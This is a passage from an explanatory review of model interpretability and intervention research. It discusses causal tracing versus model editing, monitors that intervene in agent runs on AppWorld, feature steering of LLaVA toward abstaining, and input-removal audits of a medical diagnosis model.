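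One possible reason is that tracing finds where information passes in the unedited model, while an edit only has to change the output. Later layers build on the running vector, so a strong enough change at many layers could override the original fact. The result does not show that tracing was wrong about where the information was.

The agent experiments led to much the same conclusion three years later. In runs that help could rescue, the first mistake usually came in the last third, but help was most useful in the middle. Intervening at a step that a judge had marked as wrong gained less than intervening at one marked as right. Li and colleagues also trained versions of their monitor on different targets. With a monitor that looked back over finished runs, Gemma scored 73.4% on AppWorld when the monitor was trained on the measured effect of intervening, but only 69.3% when it was trained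 on which runs had failed. Without help, Gemma scored 69.0%.

Tools that examine a model's internals also need to outperform simpler ones, and sparse features were only slightly better than ordinary activations at steering LLaVA towards abstaining. The patching results that showed Llama adding months correctly but then failing to convert the sum are more promising for debugging, because they separate two faults that produce the same wrong answer. Finding out whether this leads to a better repair requires an experiment on the repair itself.

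Intervening on a model's input can already help with audits. Decision2Care takes about two seconds per patient, so Bao and colleagues could remove a test result and run the diagnosis again. Removing two enzyme measurements, lipase and amylase, lowered accuracy for pancreatitis by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. The researchers also traced each of the four confident errors to a single imaging report, which gives a reviewer something specific to check.

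Like ablation inside a network, these audits can miss a result's influence, because removing one result may have no effect if another can take its place. To detect this, an auditor has to remove results in combination, and ten results give 1,023 combinations to try.
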